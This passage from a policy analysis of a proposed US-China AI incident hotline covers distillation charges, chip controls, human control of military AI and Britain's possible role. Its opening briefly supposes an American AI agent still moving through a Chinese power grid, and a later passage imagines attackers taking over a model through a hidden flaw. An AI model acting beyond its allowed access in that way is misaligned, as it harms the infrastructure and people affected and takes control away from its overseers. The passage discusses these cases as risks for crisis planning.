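Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, replies that the AI channel does not require strategic trust, only that both countries acknowledge they are vulnerable. The *Liberty* case supports this argument, and the Chinese cases do not refute it. Beijing lost little by staying silent in 1999 or 2023, and its silence helped it express anger or avoid embarrassment. It would lose more by staying silent if an American AI agent were still moving through a Chinese power grid and Washington knew how to stop it.

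The argument is weaker when the warning has to come from Beijing. After an accident with a Chinese model, Chinese officials would have to admit a failure to a rival before their leaders had agreed on what to say. The channel might therefore carry American warnings fairly well but Chinese ones badly. Washington would soon resent the imbalance, and American companies would have another reason to keep quiet about their own accidents.

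Two changes that require little trust would help. The leaders could approve in advance a short message that duty officers may send without asking, such as "we are investigating an AI incident that may affect you". The offices could also exchange test messages every day, as American and Russian operators do on their line, so that a call would no longer be a political event. Sun's list of named contacts, incident categories and emergency procedures would supply most of what the September agreement left out.

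### Distillation, chips and suspicion

The United States accused six Chinese companies of distillation only twelve days before Bessent proposed the channel. Beijing denies the charge, which was aimed partly at the Chinese state. According to Lim and Kok, the three agencies that made it, including the National Security Agency, said the distillation probably happened with "Chinese government awareness".

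Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of use. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That is too many for casual use, but the evidence is mostly in the American companies' records, so Beijing cannot easily check the charge. The American companies also have commercial reasons to make it. The number of exchanges does not show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from them.

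Bessent wants the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, but American companies will be reluctant to share them with a country whose companies they accuse of copying their products. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects cooperation to start with sharing limited technical information that isn't sensitive.

Chips are the other main dispute. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent defended American policy partly on safety grounds. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

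Baptista and Chen report the Chinese view that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay that called for slower AI development and warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Statements like this make Beijing suspect that safety is an excuse, since a Chinese reader could fairly take the essay as a request for China to slow down while it is still behind. American officials suspect that China supports restraint because it would slow the leader most, and Trump has warned that broad limits could give China an advantage.

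Both suspicions may be partly right, since a chip restriction can reduce a real danger and also hold back a rival. In the race model, they correspond to high enmity and a small lead, which is a poor basis for any agreement to slow down. An incident channel is easier to agree on because a warning transfers no chips, models or training methods. That is probably why the governments could agree on one less than three weeks after the distillation charge.

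A dispute over another issue could still disrupt the channel. In August 2022 China cancelled military talks and suspended climate talks with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The AI dialogue resumed as part of the trade consultations, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. To keep the incident line open if the truce collapses, the two governments would need to have separated it from the rest of the relationship beforehand.

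### Military AI

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" on its own. This would go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Both governments announced the Lima commitment, but the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting includes only Xi's general call for human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. It is also unclear which actions count as "major", and most drone strikes and many cyber operations might not.

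China's formal position on autonomous weapons leaves even more open. At UN talks in 2018, it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It described such weapons by five features: they are lethal, no human intervenes at any point, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn on their own in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that chooses its own targets but has an off switch would fall outside that description. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that weapons should remain under human control, but did not make clear how much control is enough.

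American policy is flexible too. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each strike. Jiang wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began as an attempt to settle such principles among many countries. The United States and China both endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed text, including a call for human control over nuclear weapons, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither signed, and only 35 of the 85 countries present did. Britain supported all three texts. Support from the two largest military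 powers has fallen as the commitments have become more specific, though all were voluntary.

Military commitments are weaker than civilian ones mainly because nobody can check them. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but a drone that needs permission to fire may differ only in its software from one that does not. Inspectors who examined the software would learn how to defeat the weapon. Armed forces also value speed, and requiring a human to approve each step slows them down. Even the EU's AI Act, the strictest of the Western laws, does not apply to military systems.

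Human involvement is not always a sufficient safeguard, either. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) retells a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model in the spring of 2026 to produce an intelligence report indicating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Humans supervised every stage, so the understanding Bessent described would have permitted all of these steps. A rule that no single AI-generated report may justify the use of force would address this danger better, and each country could adopt it without the other's consent.

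The military and civilian channels also need a clear boundary. If an autonomous defence system in one country struck back at a network in the other, officials might not know whether to use the AI incident line or the crisis line between the armed forces. Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI. Copying each urgent message to both lines might be simpler, and any disagreement between the two sides about what counts as military would then matter less.

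### What is left for Britain

Britain can contribute most where it has its own information. Google DeepMind is based in London, British hospitals and companies can run Chinese open-weight models, and AISI tests models from both countries. If AISI found a hidden flaw that let attackers take over a Chinese model, a British official could warn Beijing without waiting for the US-China channel or asking for American secrets or permission. China could warn London in the same way about a flaw in a model that British hospitals use.

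A British line could also survive a breakdown between Washington and Beijing. Britain's AI dialogue runs through the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, while the American one has run through economic officials since September, so a collapse of the trade truce would not automatically close the British line. But two warnings about the same incident could reach different parts of the Chinese government. Britain should ask Beijing to name one office to receive both.

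Britain has some standing on nuclear weapons because in 2022 it joined France and the United States in committing to keep humans in control of decisions about their use. China took roughly the same position in its Lima statement, which apparently leaves Russia as the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty that has not. Britain could propose a common text for all five. Leading on other military AI would be harder, because Britain signed the A Coruña text but the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, did not.

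On other issues, Britain can mostly only follow. It does not control the chips or models in dispute, and it lacks the evidence to settle the distillation charge. It should also avoid setting its own threshold for incidents. If the United States and China eventually adopt one, a different British scale would class the same accident as serious in London and minor in Beijing, which is the sort of confusion the channel should prevent.

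The American and Chinese positions limit the Manchester Compact in different ways. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September, a Chinese spokesperson welcomed talks with the United States but insisted that the UN be the main channel for global governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). British and Chinese officials could still draft a form for reporting incidents now, because it is neither a global rule nor a rival to the UN. They could rehearse it with an invented accident and leave the threshold blank until Washington and Beijing agree on it.
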